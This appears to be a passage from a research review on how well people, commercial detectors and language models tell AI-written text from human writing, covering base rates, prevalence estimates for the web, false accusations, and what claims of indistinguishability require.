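A more direct test would warn some people before they look and others only afterwards. Both groups would know when they answered that AI might have been used, so their criteria should be similar. Only those warned beforehand could have searched for signs of it. If they were better at telling AI work from human work, the warning must have improved the evidence they gathered or remembered.

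Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) carried out half of this test in *Diverse Misinformation*. They told 2,016 people that the study was about communication styles, showed each of them two ten-second videos, and only then explained deepfakes and asked whether the videos were real or fake. According to Groh and colleagues, these people were right 51% of the time, whereas people in an earlier study who were judging authenticity from the start did significantly better than chance on videos from the same collection.

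The gap fits the idea that people who aren't looking for a fake overlook the signs of one. But Lovato and colleagues found it by comparing their results with those of the earlier study, not by randomly assigning people to hear about deepfakes before or after watching. The videos in one study may have been harder to judge than those in the other, and Lovato's participants had to judge from memory after answering questions about other things.

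### When AI items are rare

Judges can also learn from the items themselves how common AI is, especially if someone tells them after each one whether they were right. This may matter because of the **low-prevalence effect**, the visual-search finding described earlier that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

A higher criterion would reduce false alarms without changing d', whereas a loss of effort would lower d'. The research described earlier mostly supports a change of criterion.

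Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, looked for a similar effect with deepfakes. Participants watched silent videos of one person, each up to 12 seconds long, and said whether each was real or fake, with feedback after every answer. When half the videos were fake, people recognised 73% of the fakes and called 28% of the real videos fake. Their average d' was 1.29, and their criterion was almost exactly zero. When only 20% of the videos were fake, people detected a smaller share of the fakes.

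That drop could come from people adapting to rare fakes rather than from carelessness. For a judge with a d' of 1.29, the best criterion when 20% of the videos are fake is about 1.07. With that criterion, the judge would catch 33% of the fakes, wrongly suspect 4% of the real videos, and be right 83% of the time overall, compared with 74% at a criterion of zero.

Effort may still have played a part. When half the videos were fake, people typically responded after 2.8 seconds, although the videos lasted up to 12. They therefore used only a fraction of the available evidence even when fakes were common, and may have used less when fakes were rare. In a separate version of the experiment, Josephs and colleagues cut the videos to two seconds, which also reduced detection.

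Groh and colleagues gave each person 20 speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated, and found that this share barely affected how well people told fabricated speeches from real ones. One likely reason is that these participants received no feedback from which to learn how common fabrications were. The experiments also used different material, since one used strangers' faces and Groh and colleagues used transcripts, recordings and videos of Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

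Few other experiments vary the share of AI items. Most use equal numbers of real and AI items, as Mai and colleagues did with speech and Bray and colleagues did with faces. An even split is an efficient way to estimate both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, but Mai and colleagues acknowledge in *Warning* that deepfakes were much rarer in everyday life. If discrimination is the same where fakes are rare, d' from such an experiment still applies there, but the criterion may not. A fuller experiment would vary the actual share, the announced share and the feedback independently to show which of them affects people's verdicts.

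### Questions that imply a proportion

A researcher who never states a percentage may still imply one in the wording of a question. In one experiment, Groh and colleagues asked participants what came to mind after each speech, to avoid suggesting anything about AI. Some participants said, unprompted, that they suspected a speech was fabricated.

| What the researchers asked | Implied share of fakes or AI items |
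|---|---|
| "What comes to mind?" (Groh and colleagues) | None |
| Was anything out of the ordinary? (Lewis and colleagues, unwarned groups) | None |
| Which of these five are fake, if at least one is? (Lewis and colleagues, warned group) | At least 20% |
| Which of these two did a human write? (*Can Humans Detect AI?*) | Exactly 50% |

The implied proportion can be false, as it mostly was in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026). Daniel Tabach asked 21 people to write opinion pieces for and against remote work, and let them all use the same chatbot. He warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. His 251 judges saw pairs of documents, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and did not know that both writers had been able to use AI.

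Tabach scored how closely each document matched the chatbot's replies, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact copy. The median score was 0.978 for unwarned writers and 0.953 for warned ones, so the typical document in either group was almost entirely the chatbot's text. Only six of the 41 documents contained little or none of it. If the pairs drew evenly on all the documents, at most about a third of pairs could have included a largely human-written document. The accurate answer for most pairs was therefore "neither", which the judges could not give.

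Over 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer's document 54.13% of the time. This figure measures only which document in each pair seemed more human, and a judge who believed a machine had written both still had to choose one. It does not measure accuracy, because most pairs had no right answer.

This result is also weak evidence that a warning makes people write in a more human way. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two documents 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the share falls to 52.11%, which would not differ significantly from 50% even if every answer were independent. They were not, as Tabach acknowledges, because each judge gave about eight answers and each document appeared in many pairs.

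### Language models told the proportion

Laubrock told six base language models and their assistant versions, each with 4 to 12 billion parameters, that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by AI, and used the same texts each time. Experimenters have seldom varied the stated share this way with people.

He measured each model's preference as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "AI" and "human" as the next word. He also asked every question with the two answers in both orders.

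The announced share mainly moved the criterion. Raising the share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of the 72 combinations of model, text collection and answer order, and towards "human" in none. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share they were told, so the criterion could not move. In the 14 combinations where the answers varied freely, the criterion moved reliably every time, but d' moved reliably in only three.

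When the stated proportion of AI-made items rose from 20% to 80%, the models' odds of AI should have risen 16-fold. The base models raised them too little, by a factor of between about 1.2 and 4, and five of the six assistants raised them too much, by a factor of between about 39 and 56,000. The sixth, the assistant version of OLMo 3, shifted almost exactly as much as its base model.

The wording of the sentence made a large difference. The original sentence stated the share of AI texts first, so Laubrock repeated the test on three pairs of models with the human share first. The table gives the shifts on the logarithmic scale.

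| Model | Base model, human share first | Assistant, AI share first | Assistant, human share first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.16 | 10.65 | 5.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.35 | 5.39 | 4.37 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.48 |
| Ideal judge | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

Changing the wording nearly halved the shift in the Gemma assistant, although both wordings give the same information. Reversing the order of the possible answers, "human or AI", also changed the criterion by 0.78 on average, about two thirds of the effect of raising the announced share from 20% to 80%. One base model, OLMo 2, classified 89% of the chat messages as AI with one order and none of them with the other.

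Part of the excess arose because the assistants gave more extreme odds in general. To allow for this, Laubrock divided each shift by the spread of the model's preferences among texts of the same kind. With the original wording, the announced share still gained weight relative to the texts in five of the six assistants. When the wording put the human share first, the announced share gained weight in Gemma 3 4B but not in OLMo 2. The benchmark of 2.77 also assumes that a model's preference between two words represents its estimate of the probability that AI wrote the text, which may not be true.

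Anyone who uses a language model as a judge can check for these effects by giving it the same texts several times and varying the stated proportion of AI-made texts, the wording and the order of the answer options.

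## How common AI output is, and how readers suspect it

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what share of the items were made by AI. Nobody knows that share on the web or in a bookshop, so researchers have to estimate it with detectors that make mistakes, and readers mostly have to guess.

### From flagged pages to AI pages

A detector flags some of the AI pages in a collection and some of the human ones. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, H the detector's hit rate and F its false alarm rate, then

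flagged share = *p*H + (1 − *p*)F

and solving for *p* gives

true share = (flagged share − F) / (H − F)

Suppose a detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 11% of a collection. The true share of AI pages is (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 8%. Out of 10,000 pages, the detector has flagged 640 of the 800 AI pages and 460 of the 9,200 human ones. If it flags 65% of another collection, the true share there is 80%. The flagged share is too low in this case because the AI pages the detector misses outnumber the human pages it flags. For this detector, the two kinds of error cancel out only when 20% of the pages are AI.

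The correction works only if H and F are accurate for the pages being studied, and errors in F matter most where AI is rare. This detector would flag 5% of a collection that contained no AI pages. A researcher who believed its false alarm rate was 3% would conclude that 2.6% of those pages were AI.

### A quarter of the web, or less

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, from October 2026, applies a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots that the nonprofit Common Crawl took between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers scored every page with an open version of Pangram, a commercial detector. They also scored the pages containing English with a second detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models.

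The researchers measured the false alarm rates on pages archived before 2022, when very little web text came from language models, so they treated nearly every flag as a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, although they had set it to flag only 1% of human texts in a standard test collection. Its false alarms clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered many of them. As a check, they ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

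The researchers couldn't measure the hit rate on old pages, so they estimated it from collections of known AI texts. For English, they left out texts that resembled the open detector's training material, which lowered its estimated hit rate on fully AI-written text from 89.9% to 72.5%. Keeping those texts would have made the final estimate of AI text on the web about a fifth too low. In other languages, the hit rate was only 36.3%.

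A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, because a page that both flag is then much more likely to be AI. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 of the old human pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so their false alarms seem independent. But in the model, Binoculars' estimated hit rate on web pages was barely above its false alarm rate, so it contributed little and the results depend mainly on one detector.

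For each type of page, the statistical model estimated the error rates and the share of AI pages together. It then weighted each type by how common it is. "AI pages" here include pages that a person wrote and an AI edited.

| Type of page, August 2026 | Estimated share that is AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|
| All pages | about 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
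| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

The most central sites are those that many other well-connected sites link to, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The least central include small businesses and personal pages. Someone who mostly reads well-known sites therefore sees less AI text than the overall figure suggests. The gap between .com and .gov remains large among pages of the same language, length and centrality.

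The share also changes quickly. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. A reader still relying on an accurate January 2025 figure in August 2026 would have underestimated the share by about 13 points.

Individual flags can be unreliable even when the overall estimate is sound. If a fifth of bilingual pages are made by AI, a detector with a hit rate of 72.5% and a false alarm rate of 28.5% will flag about 37% of all pages, and about three in five of those flags will be wrong. A researcher can correct the overall estimate for these errors, but not the result for any one page.

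Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same open detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found a much lower share, 10%, without correcting for the detector's errors. According to Pew Research Center, which published the analysis, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting for that false alarm rate and a hit rate of 72.5% raises the figure to only about 13%, still far below the October study's 33% for English-only pages. Errors could explain the whole gap only if the detector missed about seven in ten AI pages.

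A more likely explanation is that the studies used different cut-offs for counting a page as AI output. Pew's lower false alarm rate suggests a stricter cut-off, which would leave out more pages that an AI had only lightly edited. The October study also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Its statistical margin for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, doesn't account for such choices, so "about a quarter" is less certain than that range suggests.

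Both studies leave out much of what people read, such as posts in apps and pages behind logins. The share of AI text also depends on a page's age. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of all pages carry any date. Newspapers seem to contain less AI text. The October study cites an audit of 186,000 American articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%.

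### Suspicion in book reviews

It is harder to find out what readers assume. Participants in the 2025 study underestimated how many Americans write with chatbots, but that is little evidence of what readers expect of a web page or a book. Reviews are indirect evidence, because readers sometimes claim, unprompted, that a book was written by AI.

Dibia collected 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship and marked 38 reviews, or 4.4%, as accusations, though two of these did not mention AI. *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026) cites an analysis in which one in five randomly selected Kindle ebooks reportedly contained more than 25% AI text. The difference between these rates doesn't show that readers underestimate how common AI text is, because bestsellers aren't a random sample of ebooks and reviewers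 may not mention every suspicion.

The differences between categories are more informative. But the high rate for books about generative AI, 35.1%, comes from only 13 of 37 critical reviews, and those 13 were of three books. Dibia considers three explanations for the differences.

A book's subject may prime readers to suspect AI. Among reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 7.0% for other technical books and 4.4% for non-technical ones. But the 13.0% represents only 16 reviews, and at least nine of them must concern the same three books, because the other two AI categories produced only seven accusations between them. If those three books do contain AI text, priming may explain little of the difference. Priming should also have affected readers of books in the other two AI categories, yet those categories had accusation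 rates of about 3%, lower than the 5.7% for gardening books.

Another explanation is that some books contain visible signs of how they were made. Reviewers of gardening books complained of an author who "doesn't exist", photographs of the wrong plants, and a figure in a colouring book with leaves growing out of its head. Readers can notice these things without a theory of how AI writes. Of the 36 genuine accusations, seven relied mainly on signs like these, and another seven offered no evidence.

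The remaining explanation is that some categories actually contain more AI text. Readers were more suspicious of self-published books than of books from established publishers. That could be because more self-published books were AI-written, or only because readers believed they were.

Real prevalence and visible traces are compatible explanations, since a category with more AI books will usually have more traces for readers to find. Priming, however, could produce accusations even where there was no AI. Dibia suggests presenting identical content as being about different topics. If readers still blamed AI more often when the stated topic was AI, the cause would have to be priming or some belief about such books. Asking readers beforehand how likely they thought AI use was would help show whether the topic had changed their prior expectation.

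To test the prevalence explanation, we need to know which books contain AI text, and detectors may not be able to identify them. Dibia cites research in which leading detectors caught 97% of the literary prose that AI produced from ordinary prompts, but only 3% of the output of a model trained on a particular author's work. Authors' records of how they wrote would be better evidence, if enough authors kept them and would share them.

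Books older than ChatGPT can also help test whether a book's topic makes readers suspect AI, because every accusation against them is false. Old web pages are used to test detectors for the same reason. If old books about AI drew more accusations than old gardening books, a difference in how many were written by AI could not be the reason. Dibia found two accusations against books older than ChatGPT, one in 2024 against a book from 2018 and one in 2025 against a book from 2019. They show that false accusations happen, but two are far too few to compare topics.

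### The human default, and what replaces it

Readers have traditionally assumed that a person wrote whatever they were reading. The concealed experiments described earlier depended on this assumption, and most of their participants did not raise the possibility of AI. Readers who assume this can still notice that something is wrong, but they will look for a human explanation. In November 2018, one of the reviewers in Dibia's collection doubted that the named author had written the book. The reviewer can only have meant a human ghostwriter, but the scoring model misclassified the remark as suspicion of AI, because a similar remark today would probably refer to AI.

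There are signs that the default is weakening. De Vos interviewed Jaron Mink, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who, with colleagues, analysed more than 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments from two Reddit communities for judging whether media are AI-generated. But people who join such communities are unusually interested in the question, so their activity is weak evidence about the average reader. The accusations against old books suggest that some reviewers now use "AI-generated" as a general term for formulaic writing. Dibia's reviews come from a single collection in 2026, though, so they can't be used to measure how quickly readers' expectations are changing.

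More suspicion is useful only if readers suspect the right texts, and they often don't. The best-known evidence is *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023), in which 4,600 people across six experiments judged short self-descriptions like those on dating, job and accommodation sites. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, and neither a bonus for accuracy nor immediate feedback made much difference.

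The judges' verdicts agreed more often than chance would produce, so they must have relied on some of the same cues. They were more likely to answer "AI" when a text had grammatical problems, long words or rare word pairs, all of which were more common in the human texts. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a person, although these did not distinguish human texts from AI texts. Nonsense and repetition were better clues. A simple rule that used only other readers' reports of these two faults was right 58.8% of the time, so the judges had failed to make proper use of evidence in the texts.

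The researchers then selected AI texts that fitted people's idea of human writing. People judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts written by humans. The experiments used models from the time of GPT-3, so the particular cues are out of date, and people who write with language models every day may be much better judges. But the experiments still show that when people do no better than chance, becoming more suspicious doesn't make their accusations more reliable. The share of accusations that are correct is only the share of texts that AI wrote.

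An author falsely accused of using AI can't prove that no AI was involved in a new book, though a publication date of 2018 would clear an older one. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after making the award because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. Nobody had reached a conclusive finding when *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* described the case later that month.

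It is less clear whether accusations hurt sales. Books with at least one accusation in Dibia's collection had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, better than the 7.0 for the others, so there was no sign that suspicion had hurt them. But every book in the collection was already a bestseller, and an accusation may do more damage to a book with few other reviews. Careless suspicion also threatens some writers more than others, including those writing in a second language. One reviewer of a security guide described it as "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language".

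### When a detector makes the accusation

In a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell describes, most of the people wrongly flagged were writing in a second language. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. The average false alarm rate was 61.3%. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays, and all seven flagged 18. Several early detectors looked for predictable wording, which a careful writer with a limited vocabulary can also produce. The false alarm rate fell to 11.6% when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, which made them look more human to the detectors.

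A flag from a detector with a 61.3% false alarm rate is almost worthless as evidence. Even if the detector caught every AI essay, a flag would multiply the odds that AI wrote the essay by only 1.6. In a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, that flag would raise the chance to about 15%.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, got very different results with newer detectors. They tested 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020 and ranging from product reviews to novels, and an equal number of AI passages from each of four models. At a mid-range cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram also missed fewer than 3% of any model's passages. RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, flagged 95% of the human passages as AI.

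These results show how much the best detectors have improved, but they don't directly overturn the 2023 finding, because Jabarian and Imas did not test a separate group of non-native writers. Schnell cites a more relevant counterexample: Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from a standardised graduate admissions test and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Those detectors were made for that one kind of essay, so a general-purpose detector would need its own test.

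Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions choose a "policy cap", which Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes as the highest rate of false accusations an institution will accept. The institution then sets each detector's cut-off to stay within the cap and compares how much AI text each detector misses. The table shows the results for passages by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

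| Detector | AI passages missed with a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.35% | 0.15% |
| OriginalityAI | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 99.7% | 99.5% |

GPTZero drops from 100% to 2.9% because its scores bunch together. No available cut-off gave it a false alarm rate between zero and 0.7%, so it could meet the stricter cap only by flagging nothing.

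A cap makes the trade-off explicit and allows a fair comparison between detectors. But unless the false alarm rate is extremely low, the share of accusations that are wrong still depends on the base rate, as in the earlier count of 10,000 essays.

Some detectors may have reached that point. Pangram 4 falsely flagged two of 20,100 old web pages, a rate of about 0.01%, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *On Substack-Pangram Partnership* reports the company's own estimate as 0.0041%. If such a detector catches 90% of AI texts, a flag multiplies the odds of AI by at least 9,000, which would outweigh almost any reasonable prior expectation. The next table tests this argument, assuming a 90% hit rate throughout.

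| False alarm rate | Flags that are right if 0.1% of texts are AI | If 1% are AI | If 50% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0041% | 96% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 0.15% | 38% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 65% | 99.4% |
| 4.5% | 2% | 17% | 95% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the argument holds for the first two rows. It fails when the false alarm rate is capped at 0.5%, because about a third of the accusations would be wrong. The base rate becomes nearly irrelevant only when the false alarm rate is far lower than it.

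Showing that a false alarm rate is low enough takes a lot of human text. Pangram raised no false alarms on 1,992 passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, the middle row. An institution that wanted at most one in 20 of its accusations to be wrong, at a prevalence of 1%, would need a rate below about 0.05%. To be reasonably sure of that, it would have to run the detector on some 6,000 human texts without a false alarm. Those texts should resemble the ones it means to judge. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false alarm rate rose to 1.9% for product reviews and 2.5% for restaurant reviews, though the samples were small. At a rate of 2.5% and a prevalence of 1%, most flags would be wrong.

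A detector with a low false alarm rate can still miss AI text. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages by well-known writers and on AI passages by three recent models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three caught nearly every AI passage from a simple prompt. But when the models imitated an author's style from five examples, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones. The chance that an unflagged text is AI also depends on the base rate. If half of a set of papers were AI and a detector missed a quarter of those but had no false alarms, an unflagged paper would have a 20% chance of being AI. If only 1% of the papers were AI, the chance would be about 0.25%.

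A flag on a text that mixes human and AI writing can be right about AI involvement and still support a false accusation. In one collection of essays and scientific texts that people co-wrote with language models, the models typically produced 77% of the text, and open Pangram flagged 94.2% of the pieces. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap would spare people who use AI only to correct their grammar, but they tested only entirely human or entirely AI passages, so their results can't confirm this.

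Suppose a university allows AI grammar correction but forbids AI-written essays. Out of 10,000 essays, AI wrote 100, students wrote 3,000 with AI grammar correction, and students wrote 6,900 without AI. A detector flags 90% of the AI-written essays, 5% of the corrected ones and 0.01% of the rest, or about 90, 150 and 1. AI was involved in 240 of the 241 flagged essays, but only 90 of the 241, or 37%, broke the rules. The relevant false alarm rate is the share of all permitted essays that the detector flags, about 1.5%, rather than the 0.01% rate on unaided essays. To measure that rate, the university would have to test the detector on corrected essays as well as unaided ones.

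## What a claim of human-likeness requires

The best detectors in the previous section separated AI text from human writing almost perfectly, yet researchers regularly conclude that the two are indistinguishable. They usually argue that judges called AI output and human output "human" about equally often, so the judges could not tell them apart, and therefore nothing in the output distinguishes them.

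Each statement is stronger than the one before it. The observation is about the verdicts a group of people gave in one study. The first conclusion is about what those people could do, and the second extends this to every possible judge.

### Equal pass rates

To show that judges accept AI and human items equally often, a study must give them enough of both. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate news fragments from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). The participants did not know that language models had written about 98% of the fragments. The average ratings of machine and human fragments did not differ significantly, and the paper concludes that people cannot tell them apart.

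If the 2,318 judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 were of human writing, and the estimated difference could be off by about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. Loth and colleagues add that the result holds for the human fragments alone, but a set with no machine fragments can't show whether people distinguish the two. The total of 2,318 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 1,054 participants each judged at least five fragments, which would make at least 5,270 judgments.

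The lopsided mixture also makes another finding ambiguous. People who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). But because machines wrote 98% of the fragments, anyone who leans towards answering "machine" scores well, so this familiarity may only have made people more suspicious.

Expectations matter even when a study includes plenty of human items. The judge described earlier, who has a d' of 1 and expects one item in ten to be AI, accepts 95.5% of AI items and 99.65% of human items as human-made. With 100 items of each kind, that is a difference of about four acceptances, which could easily be mistaken for no difference.

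*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) describes an experiment by Kober and colleagues in which 21 women talked with an AI and with a human experimenter. Participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The sample is small, but a researcher who had tested only the uninformed participants could have called the AI indistinguishable from a person.

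### Failing to find a difference

When verdicts on AI and human items don't differ significantly, the judges may be unable to tell the items apart, or the study may be too small to detect their ability. A d' with an interval around it shows how much ability is consistent with the data.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* placed undisclosed AI agents in groups of three that worked together by text chat. Afterwards, 786 participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI. They called 31.7% of the AIs and 27.6% of the humans "AI", which gives a sensitivity (d') of 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.26. The paper describes this as no better than chance, but the data fit a small ability to tell them apart just as well. At the top of the interval, a judge who favored neither answer would be right 55% of the time.

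Participants also rated how human each teammate seemed on a seven-point scale. The AIs averaged 5.10 and the humans 5.40, a gap too large to put down to chance. People may have sensed a difference that their verdicts did not show. Alternatively, they may have given lower ratings to the contrarian agents, since about half of the AIs were instructed to be contrarian. People trusted those agents less than they trusted humans, but trusted the supportive agents about as much as humans.

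The paper also concludes that detection was uniformly poor, because individual scores clustered around zero. But each participant judged only two teammates, which is far too few to measure one person's ability.

Researchers who want to show that judges can't tell AI items from human ones should decide in advance how small a d' counts as negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval falls below that limit. The result for AI teammates would meet this standard if the limit were 0.3 (56% correct for judges who don't favor either answer), but not if it were 0.2 (54%). About 300 independent judgments of AI items and 300 of human ones give a margin of roughly ±0.2. Halving that margin takes four times as many judgments.

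### Encoding and readout

Even a very precise d' of zero would show only that these judges couldn't tell AI outputs from human ones. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why judges might fail. In a failure of **encoding**, AI and human outputs overlap so closely that the text contains no usable information about its source. In a failure of **readout**, the information is there but the judge doesn't extract it. Only a failure of encoding would justify calling the output indistinguishable, and a pass rate can't show which failure occurred.

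To separate them, the researchers used answers to the Strange Stories test, in which people read about a deception, a joke or a misunderstanding and explain what a character was thinking. They kept only correct answers, so that nobody could pick out the AI by its mistakes. This produced 119 pairs of a human answer and a GPT-4 answer, and 120 pairs of a human answer and a GPT-5 answer. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair, knowing that one answer was human and the other was AI. Some had to pick out the AI's answer and others the human's. Each model also judged the pairs that contained its own answers.

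The researchers measured encoding by scoring the answers on 12 features, such as length, punctuation, repetition and typing errors. They fitted a simple statistical model that weighted these features to predict which answer in a pair was the human one. It was right for 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of the pairs with GPT-5 (95% interval 87.5% to 97.5%). The table gives the judges' d'.

| Judge | GPT-4 pairs, find the AI | GPT-4 pairs, find the human | GPT-5 pairs, find the AI | GPT-5 pairs, find the human |
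|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| The model that wrote the AI answers | 0.79 | −1.11 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

These values are calculated directly from the hit and false alarm rates, without the √2 correction for seeing two items, so they are not comparable with the d' values for three-party tests. With the GPT-5 pairs, people were right about 65% of the time when looking for the AI and 55% when looking for the human. GPT-5 was right roughly nine times in ten. Each pair received only eight verdicts per instruction, so the maximum d' was about 2.6, the value for eight correct verdicts after the usual correction for perfect scores. GPT-5's d' was close to that maximum.

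The simple statistical model's 92.5% shows that the answers contained plenty of information about their source, so people scored low mostly because they failed to use it. The comparison puts people at a disadvantage, since the model had learned from labelled pairs and each person saw one pair without feedback. But a claim that nothing distinguishes the outputs is false if any judge, however well trained, can tell them apart.

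People's choices suggest they went wrong by expecting AI to write like an older model. GPT-4's answers were longer than the human ones, and people rightly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than the human ones, but had denser punctuation and fewer typos. People made little use of these differences and still gave weight to length. Frequent chatbot users avoided this mistake when looking for the AI.

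The researchers summarised such mismatches with a measure called alignment, which compares the weights that best separate the answers with the weights that guided a judge's choices. Alignment is 1 when the two sets match in proportion and direction, and −1 when the judge's weights are all reversed. On the GPT-5 pairs, people's alignment was 0.62 when asked to find the AI and 0.35 when asked to find the human, while GPT-5's was about 0.92 in both cases.

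The wording of the task mattered, possibly because it changed how people weighed the features. Someone looking for a machine may notice tidy punctuation, while someone looking for a person may search for warmth, which could be a poorer guide in short answers about a story. Zhao and colleagues did not test that explanation. In practice, the effect of wording means that two small studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same answers, since a study of 100 people would usually detect an accuracy of 65% and usually miss one of 55%.

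Judges' explanations may not reveal which features they used. GPT-5 named detail and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but it treated both as signs of a human when making its choices. The alignment between its explanations and its choices was about 0.30, lower than people's. Asking a model why it suspected AI is therefore a poor way to learn what style it expects from AI.

The models answered questions about only eight stories, and their prompts did not ask them to sound human. A prompt that asked for typing errors and looser punctuation might remove much of what distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones. Encoding has to be measured again for each model, prompt and kind of text.

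People also failed to use the available evidence in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, where a computer could classify the teammates as human or AI very accurately from their messages. Participants relied instead on impressions of speed, fluency and scriptedness, which were only weakly related to who was an AI. Similarly, in the hidden-face experiment, ratings by people who knew nothing of AI distinguished the faces that informed judges got wrong. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in three-party games also reflected judges' failure to use differences that were present.

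### Better judges

However many judges fail to tell an output from human work, they can't prove that it is indistinguishable, because one successful judge would refute the claim. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 language models the same 860 documents and asked whether a human or an AI had written the prose. Guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55%, GPT-5.2, from 2025, scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%. A researcher who had relied on GPT-4o would have wrongly concluded that the AI and human prose were nearly indistinguishable, when GPT-4o was just a weak judge.

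On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, which matches Pangram. The models did less well when a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or polished the prose. Fable 5.2 recognised 81% of those texts as AI prose, and they included texts that an AI had edited only very lightly.

A judge can also succeed without using the text's style. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a document must be human because a date in it fell before language models existed. That amounts to setting the prior expectation of AI authorship to zero, and it fails when an AI has rewritten an old text. When Opus 5.5 used the argument on AI prose with human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. To find out how much the dates mattered, Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. This altered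 no more of Opus 5.5's verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, so its success mostly depended on other evidence.

Some people are far better than others at telling AI writing from human writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge nonfiction articles in batches of 60, half of them written by AI. On the first batch, four people who did not use language models for writing labeled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI, a d' of about 0.1. Five experts who often used language models for writing averaged 93% and about 4%, a d' of roughly 3.2. Researchers who tested only the first group could have concluded that the AI articles were indistinguishable from the human ones.

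The five experts judged four more batches, one of which contained articles that OpenAI's o1-Pro had written with instructions to avoid known signs of AI. Their majority vote was wrong about one of all 300 articles. It labeled none of the 150 human articles as AI, though the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%.

These results describe exceptional readers. Russell and colleagues tested ten experienced people on five difficult examples, and only five passed. Four of those then classified at least 90% of the first batch correctly and joined the one original participant who had done so. The experts' scores on the first batch therefore partly reflect selection, though the other 240 articles were a fresh test. Six of the ten recruits did not qualify, so frequent use of ChatGPT isn't enough to make someone an expert. One expert also caught none of the 30 disguised o1-Pro articles,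 a failure that can't be seen in the majority vote.

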